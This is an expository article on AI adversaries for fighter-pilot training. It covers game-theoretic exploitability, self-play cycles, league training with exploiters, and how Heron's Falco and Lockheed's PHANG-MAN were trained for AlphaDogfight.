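An opponent that never changes is useful for research, but training against it can teach pilots habits that work in the simulator and fail in real combat. This is called negative training. If pilots had kept training against the 1973 version of AML, they might have learned to dive whenever it got behind them because it would pull out early, even though a human opponent might have followed them down.

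The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) began the Not So Grand Challenge, named for its modest budget, to find better adversaries. According to Aptima's *Despite AI imperfections, the ‘best of’ AI adversaries could improve Fighter Pilot*, the existing computer-generated forces followed fixed scripts, which trainees learned to "game" as they improved. Novices could make mistakes so unusual that the script had no response.

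Aptima, a research company, led eight firms in the work. Over two years they developed seven AI pilots and tested them in more than 70 scenarios, which varied the aircraft's starting positions, weapons and fuel. They assessed the AI pilots on 11 measures, including kills and losses, attacks on friendly aircraft, time spent within range of an opponent's weapons, and fuel management. Every AI pilot did well in some scenarios and badly in others, and none was the best in all of them. The tests did not measure what trainees learned by fighting the AI pilots.

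Aptima proposed using the unevenness by choosing a different agent for each situation. Suppose one agent beats a trainee in 70% of fights that start head-on but only 30% of those that start from behind, and another agent has the opposite record. Either agent alone would win half of an equal mix of fights, but picking the better one each time would raise this to 70%. Aptima's simplest scheme selects agents this way and can also swap them during a scenario, for instance by bringing in the one that scores most often when the trainee turns away with little fuel. However, a trainee who always met the same agent in a given situation could learn its habits there, so the selection would also need some variety.

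The agent most likely to win isn't always the best one for training. Aptima compares an unbeatable opponent to the tennis champion Rafael Nadal serving aces past a learner, who never finds out what would have improved the score. A tactic that raises a trainee's chance of winning from 1% to 5% is a big improvement, but the trainee would still lose ten fights in a row about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$) and might well abandon the tactic. Survival time is more useful feedback here because it can improve while the trainee is still losing.

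Aptima therefore also proposed asking training experts which agent would help a particular trainee, or using a statistical model to pick the next agent and scenario from the trainee's results so far. Nextgov's *Inside the Air Force Training Program* (2021) reported that the company had won a four-year AFRL contract to build this kind of "automated librarian". The contract was worth more than $5.2 million, according to Aptima's *System to smartly match AI adversaries to pilot trainees*, and seven other firms were to supply agents. If the librarian recorded results as trainees moved between agents, it would collect much of the data needed to tell whether they were adapting to specific opponents. The announcement describes the intended system but gives no results from trainees using it.

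### What pilots want from a learned opponent

Källström and colleagues interviewed three experienced pilots and surveyed 25, drawn from Swedish Air Force pilots and test pilots at the aircraft maker Saab. The pilots rated possible features of computer-controlled aircraft from 1 to 10 for three stages of training. Basic training introduces an aircraft and its systems, tactical procedure training covers typical combat situations, and mission training prepares teams for whole operations.

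In basic training, the pilots wanted predictable opponents. Someone learning to use a new sensor needs a target that behaves the same way each time, without distracting surprises. The survey described challenging opponents as able to discover and exploit flaws in a trainee's tactics. These opponents received a low median rating for basic training and high ones for the two later stages. The pilots also valued surprise more in the later stages, partly because trainees who know how a scenario will unfold start to rely on that knowledge instead of on good tactics.

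They also wanted opponents to make mistakes. Human pilots who play the enemy in training sometimes make small errors on purpose so that trainees can learn to exploit them. Exploiting an opponent's weakness is therefore part of a fighter pilot's job, and it becomes negative training only when real opponents don't share the weakness. When an agent follows a particular adversary's doctrine, as the pilots also wanted, learning its habits is the purpose of the exercise, provided that those habits match the real adversary's.

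Decision Science, AML's developer, had also made a version of the program that fought copies of itself. Its users could randomly vary quantities such as the program's decision time and its estimate of the range, mostly by up to 20% either way. This would make an opponent less exact, but it wouldn't remove a consistent habit such as pulling out of dives too early.

The Swedish researchers also had people fly with trained agents as partners in a simulation. Three simulator engineers, two of them experienced pilots but not fighter pilots, each flew five rounds with two agents, trying to intercept three intruders. Mixed teams and all-agent teams both succeeded 80% of the time, and the humans were quicker to switch targets when two aircraft went after the same intruder. The study reports averages over the rounds, so it does not show whether people got better at working with the agents.

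### Fighting trained agents in newer systems

Freethink's *Human battles AI fighter jet in first man vs. machine test flight* describes a 2020 flight in which Daniel Robinson, an experienced F-22 pilot, fought a virtual Chinese stealth fighter from a real aircraft. He took off from Camarillo, California, wearing a headset that displayed the fighter. His company, Red 6, made the display, and another company, EpiSci, made the agent that flew the virtual fighter. Unlike Banger, pilots who train this way feel the acceleration of every turn, so the training is unlikely to teach them to rely on repeated 9 g maneuvers.

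EpiSci had taken part in the AlphaDogfight programme, but it built this agent to teach. The Batch's *Phantom Menace* reports that the agent combined machine learning with hand-written rules, and that EpiSci could limit it to behaviour useful for beginners while it still reacted to the pilot's tactics and errors. The flight tested whether the agent and the headset worked together in the air. Red 6 said the flight had no winner or loser, and a single demonstration can't show learning over repeated fights.

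A Swiss system makes repeated fights much easier to arrange. In *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) connected trained agents to VR-Forces, a simulation tool that defence organisations use. Several people can fly at once, against the agents or alongside them, from a simulator cockpit with a joystick or controller. The agents learn through self-play in a separate JSBSim environment before they enter VR-Forces.

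Each agent has three policies for controlling its aircraft. One attacks aggressively, one tries to get behind the opponent and one tries to escape. A fourth policy, the commander, chooses between them during the fight. A pilot can therefore learn both how the agent flies under each policy and what makes it switch. For example, a pilot who noticed that a certain position made the commander choose escape could use that position to end an attack. With all four policies fixed, this might keep working from one fight to the next.

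The connection to VR-Forces could create other habits for pilots to exploit. The connection can either send the agent's control commands to VR-Forces, which calculates how the aircraft moves, or calculate the movement in JSBSim and send only the result. With the JSBSim option, the agent's aircraft may handle differently from the pilot's, as AML's did. A pilot who learned a tactic that depended on this difference would be learning about this particular set-up.

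So far, Selmonaj and colleagues have tested the agents against other programs. In simulated ten-against-ten battles, agents with a commander won 80% of the time against opponents that used a fixed mix of the three modes. The researchers plan to record how people behave when they fight the agents and to ask pilots for feedback, mainly to make the agents more realistic. The recordings could also show whether a pilot's results improve from fight to fight, if the researchers keep each agent's policies fixed for long enough.

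## Fixed policies and what makes one exploitable

Freezing an agent's policy lets a pilot study the same opponent indefinitely. Whether this helps the pilot win depends on a separate property, exploitability, which measures how much the policy loses by against the opponent best suited to beat it. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random a third of the time never changes strategy, yet an opponent who knows this still can't expect to win more often than they lose. But an opponent can win every round against a player who strictly rotates through rock, paper and scissors once they notice the pattern, even though that player's move changes each time.

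### Value, best response and exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other loses. A dogfight is zero-sum if a win scores 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, because the two scores always add up to 1, and subtracting ½ from each makes the total zero. Engineers have described air combat this way for more than fifty years. Baron, Kleinman and Serbin (1972), in *A study of the Markov game approach to tactical maneuvering problems*, treated combat in two dimensions as a Markov game, in which both players' choices determine how the situation changes at each step. Austin, Carbone and colleagues (1990), in *Game theory for automated maneuvering during air-to-air combat*, used a matrix of scores to choose maneuvers for aircraft fighting low over hilly terrain.

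A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one action for everything the player might observe. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities for choosing among pure strategies. Let $u(x, y)$ be the agent's expected score when the agent uses mixed strategy $x$ and the pilot uses $y$. If there are no draws, this is the agent's chance of winning. The value of the game is

$$v = \max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y).$$

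Either the agent commits to a strategy first and the pilot picks the reply that hurts the agent most, or the pilot commits first and the agent replies. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order makes no difference.

A strategy that reaches the maximum on the left is optimal. It guarantees the agent at least $v$ against everyone, including an opponent who knows its probabilities. The pilot's best response to $x$ is the strategy that does best against it, and the exploitability of $x$ is the agent's shortfall when the pilot uses that response:

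$$e(x) = v - \min_y u(x, y).$$

An optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero, no matter what a pilot learns about it. Exploitability is measured against the best response, and learning can at most lead the pilot to that response.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent can open with a head-on pass or go for a turning fight, and the pilot can accept the merge or avoid it. The table gives invented numbers for the agent's chance of winning for each combination.

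| | Pilot accepts the merge | Pilot avoids the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent makes a head-on pass | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Agent goes for a turning fight | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If the agent always goes head-on, the pilot should avoid the merge. If the pilot always avoids it, the agent should switch to the turning fight. The pilot should then accept the merge, which makes the head-on pass the agent's best choice again. Since any predictable choice has a counter, the agent does best to randomise. If it goes head-on with probability $p$, its chance of winning is

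$$0.95p + 0.70(1-p) = 0.70 + 0.25p$$

against a pilot who accepts the merge, and

$$0.60p + 0.80(1-p) = 0.80 - 0.20p$$

against one who avoids it. The pilot will choose whichever is lower. The first rises with $p$ and the second falls, so the agent's guarantee is highest where they are equal, at $p = 2/9$. It then wins about 0.756 of its fights whatever the pilot does. By accepting the merge 4/9 of the time, the pilot can hold any agent to the same figure, so the value of the game is 0.756.

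The agent that goes head-on 2/9 of the time has a fixed policy. A pilot could watch it for a thousand fights, work out that frequency exactly and still lose three fights in four.

An agent that always goes head-on wins 0.60 of its fights once the pilot avoids the merge, so its exploitability is about 0.156. An agent that always chooses the turning fight has an exploitability of about 0.056. If an agent strictly alternates between the two, a pilot who spots the pattern can hold it to an average win rate of 0.65, so its exploitability is about 0.106.

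An exploitable agent can still do well in tests. Against a pilot who always accepts the merge, the agent that always goes head-on wins 95% of its fights, while the optimal agent wins 76%. A developer who tested both only against such pilots would choose the exploitable agent.

Definitions of exploitability vary between papers. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, average the result over both seats, so their measure applies to a pair of policies. For an agent that always goes head-on and a pilot who always accepts, this measure would be $(0.95 - 0.60)/2 = 0.175$.

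### Why improvement alone doesn't reveal a weakness

The pilot now gets a third option, a careless way of flying that loses 99% of the time whatever the agent does. Adding it doesn't change the value of the game, because a sensible pilot never uses it. The next table shows the pilot's chance of winning.

| Pilot's choice | Against the optimal agent | Against an agent that always goes head-on |
|---|---|---|
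| Flies carelessly | 1% | 1% |
| Accepts the merge | 24% | 5% |
| Avoids the merge | 24% | 40% |

A pilot who stops flying carelessly against the optimal agent raises their win rate from 1% to about 24%. That agent has no weakness to find, so the pilot has only stopped making a mistake. Another pilot, facing the agent that always goes head-on, learns to avoid the merge and rises from 5% to 40%. The 40% shows that this pilot has found a weakness, since no one can win more than 24% in the long run against optimal play. Without that benchmark, the size of the improvement would not distinguish the two cases. Banger's last fight, which was longer but still a loss, is consistent with either explanation.

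The benchmark for a real simulator is harder to find. AlphaDogfight gave both sides the same aircraft and neutral starts. If both sides could also fly the same policies, neither could guarantee more than half the points, so the value would be 0.5. By that standard, an agent is exploitable if any opponent, human or program, can beat it more than half the time. But humans can't aim as precisely as a program, so the agent's guarantee against humans alone may be well above 0.5. For example, if optimal play would hold humans to 24% of fights, a pilot who learned to win 35% would have found a weakness, even though the agent still won most of the time. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that calculating an exact best response requires going through the whole game tree, so researchers have to estimate exploitability in large games.

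The example also assumes that each side chooses before seeing the other's choice, which is only partly true of a dogfight. AlphaDogfight agents had perfect information about both aircraft, but the two sides set their controls at the same time. Rudolph and colleagues classify any game with simultaneous moves as an imperfect-information game. The optimal policy in such games may have to randomise, which is never necessary in chess because the players take turns and see every move.

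It is unclear how much randomness a dogfight calls for. At 50 steps a second, each side sees the other's moves almost immediately, so neither can hide much. But a hard turn at the merge uses up speed that the aircraft can't quickly recover, so some choices commit a pilot for much longer than one step.

### How self-play can miss the optimum

Self-play rewards a policy for beating the opponents it meets in training. In the worked example, the head-on pass is the better choice against any group of opponents that accepts the merge more than 4/9 of the time. An agent that trains against such a group will drift towards always going head-on. As it drifts, it wins more often in training but becomes easier to exploit.

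*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of overfitting in simple grid worlds, including one where agents tagged each other with beams of light. Policies trained together did not generalise well to other policies, and the problem grew worse when the agents saw less of their surroundings. AlphaDogfight agents saw everything, so they may have overfitted less.

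Cycles are a second obstacle. Self-play against the latest copy assumes that a policy which beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every agent has a rating $f$ and the result of a match depends only on the difference:

$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w).$$

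Here $v$ and $w$ are two agents, and a positive $\phi$ means $v$ wins. In a purely transitive game the assumption holds, and self-play steadily improves the agent. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which each agent's wins against some opponents balance its losses to others. In the cyclic part, a policy can keep beating its latest opponent without improving overall.

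DeepMind (2019) describes the result as forgetting, in which an agent learns to beat its current self but loses the ability to beat an older one. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) shows this in a variant of rock-paper-scissors. When an agent trained only against its latest copy, almost all its saved versions alternated between beating and losing to earlier and later ones. Training against all past versions stopped this cycling. When training left out the older half, some of those versions beat the newest one.

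The cycling occurs across a standard family of learning rules. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that when two learners use these rules against each other in a zero-sum game, their strategies repeatedly return close to where they started. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) extends such results to a large class of games in which the score depends on the learners' parameters in a more complicated way, as with neural networks.

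Cycling is also easy to overlook. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, runs two copies of a common learning rule against each other at rock-paper-scissors, starting near the optimal mix. After 2,000 steps, one player's probability of choosing rock has fallen from 0.40 to 0.14, and both players are further from the optimal mix than at the start. A developer who watched only the win rate against the current opponent would see it stay flat, because the two policies cycle together.

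### How common cycles are

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the number of strategies that beat one another in cycles. The shape is widest at middling skill and narrows towards the best strategies.

Czarnecki and colleagues prove that very long cycles exist among strategies of intermediate strength. Suppose each player can send the other $n$ bits of information through their moves while either side can still win. Players can then use their moves to tell each other which of $2^n$ numbered strategies they are using, look up in a shared table which strategy is supposed to win, and play accordingly. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a single cycle through all $2^n$ strategies. For Go, this gives a cycle of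 at least $2^{1000}$ strategies.

The same argument applies to a dogfight. If two aircraft stayed out of range for a minute and each rolled left or right once a second, they would each send 60 bits, enough for a cycle of $2^{60}$ strategies. But these strategies lose on purpose whenever the table assigns them a loss, and no pilot would fly that way. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether good strategies form cycles, which matters to a pilot looking for a counter to a strong agent.

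The evidence on good strategies is experimental. Czarnecki and colleagues built roughly 1,000 agents of varying strength for each of several games and found the expected shape, with the most cycling among agents of middling strength. *JiangJun* (2023) reports the same pattern in more than 10,000 games of Chinese chess between players on an online platform. If dogfights have this shape too, a very strong agent should have few counters. However, none of this work tested dogfights, and some games that theorists invented don't have this shape.

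In Go, even one of the strongest players in the world can be part of a cycle in which each player beats the next. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that beats KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play, but loses to a human amateur, even though KataGo easily beats amateurs.

A strong record doesn't rule out such a counter, because the results so far may show only part of a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues make this point about agents that seem to be dominated. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would think rock was simply worse, until they learned that rock beats scissors. The same reasoning applies to an agent that seems dominant, as paper does until it meets scissors. Falco's record covers only the programs it fought, and an opponent that flew unlike any of them could do much better than they did.

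### Situations that training never creates

A policy also learns little about situations that its training opponents don't create. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent flies badly in a position that comes up in one training fight in 10,000, and loses 90% of those fights. It loses fewer than one fight in 10,000 this way, so the training algorithm gets almost no signal to correct the weakness. But if a pilot discovers the position, forces it in half of all fights, and wins 90% of those and 24% of the others, the pilot wins 57% overall, so a flaw that barely affects training results can decide a match.

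If a pilot can force a position and profit from it, the policy isn't optimal, because it doesn't guarantee the value of the game. An optimal policy may still fly badly in positions that a pilot can reach only by giving up at least as much as the pilot gains there.

Finding the important positions by chance is hard in long games. DeepMind's *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes discovering new strategies as intractable with naive self-play exploration. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) started some training games in the middle, from positions that competent players might have reached. They tested this on simple card games modified so that players had to walk across a grid to make each choice, which meant the interesting positions took many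 steps to reach. For the same amount of computing, agents trained with these starts ended up less exploitable. The starting positions came from synthetic data, so the experiments don't show how well records of human play would work.

The equivalent for a dogfight agent would be to start some training fights low, slow or in odd positions taken from fights with pilots. Lockheed Martin's team started some training fights at low altitude. This method helps only with positions that someone thought to include or that a pilot had already reached.

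### Which guarantees hold for deep reinforcement learning

Some forms of self-play provably approach optimal play. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In each round, each player chooses the best response to the other's average behaviour so far. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games, the players' average behaviour approaches an optimal pair of strategies.

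The guarantee covers the average policy, not the latest one. In the worked example, suppose the first round is a head-on pass that the pilot accepts. From then on, the agent goes head-on whenever the pilot has accepted more than 4/9 of past merges, and the pilot avoids the merge whenever the agent has gone head-on in more than 2/9 of past rounds. The agent goes head-on in the first three rounds, then chooses the turning fight for the next 21 and switches back in round 25.

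After 24 rounds, the agent has gone head-on an eighth of the time. A policy with that mix has an exploitability of about 0.024. But the latest policy is always one pure choice or the other, so if the developers froze it, its exploitability would be either 0.056 or 0.156. To get the much lower exploitability of the average with a fixed policy, they could store every past version and have the agent draw one at random before each fight.

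Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error in fictitious play shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so that four times as many rounds would halve it. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the error shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that for any such power of $t$, there is a game in which the error shrinks more slowly. In one of their games, with 76 actions per player, the error shrinks as $t^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. They designed these games to be difficult, and a dogfight may be much easier, but no general theorem guarantees this.

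Another method, double oracle, keeps a list of strategies for each player. It finds the optimal mixes within the lists, adds a best response to each mix, and repeats. In a finite game it eventually reaches the optimum, because there are only so many strategies to add. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, show that this can be very slow. In one of their games, each player picks a number and the larger number wins, with a bonus for winning by exactly one. The best choice is the highest number allowed. But if the opponent's highest number so far is 7, the best response is at most 8, so the algorithm climbs one step at a time. With 20-digit binary numbers, this takes more than a million steps. Zhang and Sandholm report that in practice, tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough for strong play.

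Lanctot and colleagues combined these ideas with deep learning in a method called policy-space response oracles. It trains a new neural network policy against a weighted mix of earlier policies, adds the new policy to the collection and updates the weights of the mix. Equal weights give fictitious play, the optimal weights give double oracle, and putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a simple form of self-play.

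The theorems assume that each new policy is a true best response, but reinforcement learning finds only an approximate one. If training misses the maneuver that beats the current mix of policies, the collection stops improving, and the developers may conclude that no such maneuver exists. They also have to stop after a limited number of rounds. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) used fictitious self-play to train a simulated fighter and produced three generations of policies. Later generations did better against the earlier ones, but this doesn't show that they would be hard for other opponents to beat.

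The table below includes two further families of methods. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for poker, tracks how much better each action would have done in each situation. Regularised methods reduce the cycling by penalising a policy for moving too far from a reference policy.

| Method | What theorems guarantee | What remains with deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play against the latest copy | Steady progress if the game has no cycles | No general guarantee |
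| Fictitious play | The average policy approaches the optimum | No guarantee when best responses are approximate |
| Double oracle | An optimum after finitely many rounds | No guarantee if training misses a best response |
| Counterfactual regret minimisation | The average policy approaches the optimum | An error that depends on how well the network approximates |
| Regularised methods | For some versions, the latest policy itself converges | Good results in tests, but no general guarantee |

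*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) proves that two regularised methods come as close as desired to an optimum in one broad class of games, even when each player has only a rough estimate of how to improve. But no method can get a neural network to an optimal policy that the network can't represent.

Garrido-Merchán calls self-play with a single network and no averaging "not sound" for games of imperfect information, meaning that it lacks theoretical guarantees, though it may still perform well. Heinrich and Silver (2016) gave the theory early support in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, where a neural version of fictitious play came close to optimal play in a small poker game in which ordinary reinforcement learning diverged. But when Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms in 7,000 training runs, general-purpose methods that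 adjust a single policy step by step matched or beat the deep versions of fictitious play, double oracle and regret minimisation. Rudolph's team used an unusually strong reward for keeping the policy random, which probably explains some of the difference from earlier results. Their five test games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and four were hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex, so the results could be different for a dogfight.

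The training method and record of an agent like Falco don't show whether a pilot could exploit it. *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning* (2025) gives an example of a weaker guarantee. Its method reaches optimal play in turn-based games if it runs long enough, and if it stops early, it can still protect the agent against a set of opponent policies that the designer chose in advance. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, and the protection doesn't extend to a pilot who flies in a way the designer left out.

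## How league training closes some weaknesses and leaves others

A policy learns to counter only the opponents it meets in training, so league training trains it against a population of different agents as well as copies of itself. Brett Darcey, a vice president at Heron, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* that the company trained Falco in a league much like the one behind AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II. DeepMind published the AlphaStar league's design in detail, including the agents meant to find weaknesses in the others.

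### AlphaStar's exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a league with three kinds of agents. Main agents trained to beat everyone. Main exploiters trained only against the current main agents, so they could rely on a trick that beat those agents even if it lost to everybody else. League exploiters searched for weaknesses that the whole league shared. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by trying to expose the player's flaws instead of trying to beat every opponent. Twelve agents, three of them main agents, trained at once, and the league accumulated almost 900 saved versions over 44 days.

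Main agents also met an opponent more often the more often it beat them, a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. The earlier example of an agent that can go head-on or choose a turning fight shows what this adds. Suppose the agent's league contains 70 opponents that accept the merge and 30 that avoid it. If it meets them all equally often, it does best by always going head-on, which gives it an exploitability of 0.156. But that agent loses 40% of its fights against the opponents that avoid the merge and only 5% against the rest. With prioritised sampling, the avoiders therefore make up

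$$\frac{30 \times 0.40}{30 \times 0.40 + 70 \times 0.05} \approx 77\%$$

of its fights, and it begins to choose the turning fight. If it shifts gradually, it settles at going head-on about 73% of the time, with an exploitability of 0.10. An exploiter would then discover that avoiding the merge still pays. Once the league had saved about 58 copies of that exploiter, the agent would reach the optimal mix. Prioritised sampling closes part of the gap in this example, and the exploiter closes the rest.

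DeepMind measured the effect of exploiters in a smaller experiment with one map and one match-up. Main agents alone reached 1540 on Elo, the rating system used in chess. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the agents trained without exploiters. A separate measure of the whole league's resistance to exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

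An agent can also have a high rating despite having forgotten how to beat some of its past versions. An agent trained with self-play alone was rated 1519, close to the 1540 of an agent trained with both self-play and prioritised sampling. But its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agent.

Exploiters can miss weaknesses that their training doesn't lead them to find. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gave its exploiters specific goals and reports that they spotted weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did, so AlphaStar's league had probably missed some. DeepMind quotes the professional player Grzegorz Komincz as saying he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". AlphaStar's high ranking doesn't settle how serious those weaknesses were. It played under an anonymous account, and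 the AlphaStar paper acknowledges that its results do not directly measure how exploitable the system is under repeated play.

### How Heron trained Falco

Heron began with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that reuses stored experience and rewards the policy for staying somewhat random. After performance stopped improving, the team switched around February or March 2020 to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns from fresh experience and limits how much each update can change the policy. Darcey blamed the plateau on soft actor-critic. However, the second attempt also benefited from what the team had learned during the first, and Lockheed Martin came second in the competition using soft actor-critic.

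Falco's simple reward depended mainly on the angle between its nose and the opponent and on the distance between them, with some additions that Darcey didn't specify. Heron wanted its agents to handle the aircraft expertly before they learned tactics, since an agent gains nothing from recognising an opportunity if it can't fly well enough to take it. In a live question-and-answer session that Aviation Today (2020) quotes, Bell said that limiting Falco to about ten commands a second also helped it be certain of a shot. One neural network handled everything from the controls to the tactics. According to Janes, Darcey contrasted this with rivals that relied on expert-written rules or divided the task among several policies.

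Falco's league contained 102 other agents. Bell told Aviation Week that they differed in their rewards, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft, and said this variety enabled Falco to beat any opponent. Bell also said, according to Tech Monitor, that the agents flew in different patterns.

It is unclear whether any of the 102 were exploiters, agents trained specifically to beat Falco. Darcey's comparison with AlphaStar suggests that some might have been, but Darcey and Bell both describe only a varied population from which Heron picked the winners. Without exploiters, the league would have exposed a weakness only if one of its members happened to fly in a way that took advantage of it.

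Heron also had people look for faults in its agents. Janes reports that Heron replayed their flights in the viewing tool TacView and held debriefs with a subcontractor. The company also kept two virtual-reality cockpits in its office, which Darcey said helped train the agents.

The pandemic delayed the final by four months. In that time the other semi-finalists caught up with Heron, which then pulled ahead again. Darcey was not sure that Falco would have won in June or July, and described the August version as significantly more capable than the one Heron would have entered in April. A pilot who had studied the April version might have learned to expect habits that the August version no longer had.

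### Twelve years of flying or thirty-one

Accounts of how much Falco trained conflict. Overt Defense's interviewer mentioned four billion steps over five weeks, and Darcey thought each step was a tenth of a second. That comes to

$$4 \times 10^9 \times 0.1 \text{ s} = 4 \times 10^8 \text{ s} \approx 12.7 \text{ years.}$$

Yet Darcey said in the same interview that the agent had 31 years of flight time, and Aviation Week gives 30. Four billion steps would add up to 31 years only if each lasted about a quarter of a second, but the agent issued ten commands a second. At one step per command, 31 years would take 9.8 billion steps.

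Aviation Week reports "at least" 4 billion training examples, so the true number may be higher. The 31 years may also include training that Falco inherited from earlier versions. Heron's published remarks don't clarify this.

The 4 billion units of training can't have been whole fights, though some reports describe them that way. *AI Versus Ace* describes 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to roughly 12 years, which would make each dogfight a tenth of a second long. DIGIT also refers to over 4 billion simulations. If a fight lasted a minute on average, 12.7 years would hold about 6.7 million fights and 31 years about 16 million. A position that arose once in 10,000 fights would still have come up between 670 and 1,600 times, so the agent could have met a rare position many times in training without learning to fly it well.

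### Where the head-on attack came from

Heron didn't program Falco to shoot on the merge. According to Darcey, the league's agents became so good at standard maneuvers that they could seldom get a steady shot at each other, and their fights increasingly ended in draws. Some agents found they could win by opening with a head-on shot and trying to set up another if the opponent avoided it. Heron selected agents with high win rates, so it kept the ones that did this.

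A league that ranks agents by wins alone will strongly favour an agent that takes nearly even gambles over one that usually draws. As a made-up example, suppose two equally good agents draw 80% of their turning fights and each win 10%. One then switches to head-on attacks, winning 51% of its fights and losing 49%. Its win rate rises fivefold, but if a draw counts as half a win, its average score rises only from 0.50 to 0.51.

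Bell described the same approach to risk, saying that Falco would take a neutral merge if it had a 51% chance of a kill. Bell also told Sandboxx News that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk, and that Heron could make Falco more cautious.

A pilot who avoided the head-on merge would have removed Falco's best attack but still faced a capable opponent. Darcey said that in some fights against Lockheed's agent and Banger, the opponent declined the merge and the two aircraft ended up turning on separate circles. Falco then used standard maneuvers to get behind the opponent and shoot.

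Lockheed's account is less favourable to Falco. Pope and colleagues found that if their agent survived the first head-on exchange, it could generally gain and keep the better position. The two accounts are compatible, since Darcey described only some of the fights. But together they suggest that Falco turned well enough to beat Banger, though perhaps no better than Lockheed's agent.

Darcey also acknowledged that Falco would respond badly to a human partner if it expected the partner to make head-on passes too, because a human would not make them. Falco's expectations came from training with other agents in its league. Darcey suggested imitation learning, in which an agent learns from examples of human behaviour, as one way to correct this.

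### The weakness near the ground

According to Bell, Heron's agents flew below the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations at the earlier trials. Defenders tend to descend as they turn, so an agent that focuses on escaping can easily run out of altitude. Heron aimed for no such crashes at the August event. Bell doesn't explain how the team achieved this, but Lockheed's published design shows one way to do it.

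Lockheed's training penalised low flight with

$$r_{\text{deck}} = -4\left[1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right],$$

where $h$ is the aircraft's height in feet. The penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and nearly 4 at 1,200 feet, so it reaches almost full strength 200 feet above the hard deck. An aircraft losing 500 feet a second would fall from 1,400 feet to the hard deck in 0.8 seconds. The policy therefore has to learn to pull out well before the penalty begins.

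Learning to avoid a crash is harder for an agent that gives little weight to the future. Lockheed's algorithm reduced the value of a future reward by 1% for each step of delay. At 50 steps a second, a penalty five seconds away counts for 8% as much as an immediate one. At ten steps a second, it counts for about 60% as much. If Heron used a similar discount, its slower control would have made it easier for its agent to learn to avoid crashes.

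The Lockheed team also biased a quarter of its training starts towards low altitude. Its final agent didn't lose any of 300 evaluation fights to the hard deck, while its opponents lost eight that way. Those opponents were other Lockheed agents, so the result doesn't show how the agent would handle a pilot who deliberately drew it down.

Bell believed that Banger tried to do exactly that to Falco in the last fight. "Thankfully we didn't hard-deck," he told Aviation Week. But the fight was a poor test of whether Heron had fixed the problem, because its earlier agents had crashed while defending and Falco was attacking. It is also uncertain whether either aircraft came near the hard deck, since the reported altitude was 13,000 feet. To show with 95% confidence that the crash rate in defensive situations had fallen below 5%, Heron would have needed 59 of them in a row without a crash.

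If Bell was right about the plan, Banger had picked a real weakness of earlier versions of the agent, but retraining had changed the agent before Banger fought it.

### PHANG-MAN's three policies

Lockheed's agent, PHANG-MAN, divided the fight among three policies. The control-zone policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there. The two shooter policies got no reward for being behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from any direction, including head-on. The aggressive shooter got twice as much reward for a hit at 1,000 feet as for one at 2,900 feet, while the conservative shooter got the same for both. A fourth policy, the selector, chose among the three ten times a second. The team froze the three flying policies before training the selector so that its options wouldn't change as it learned.

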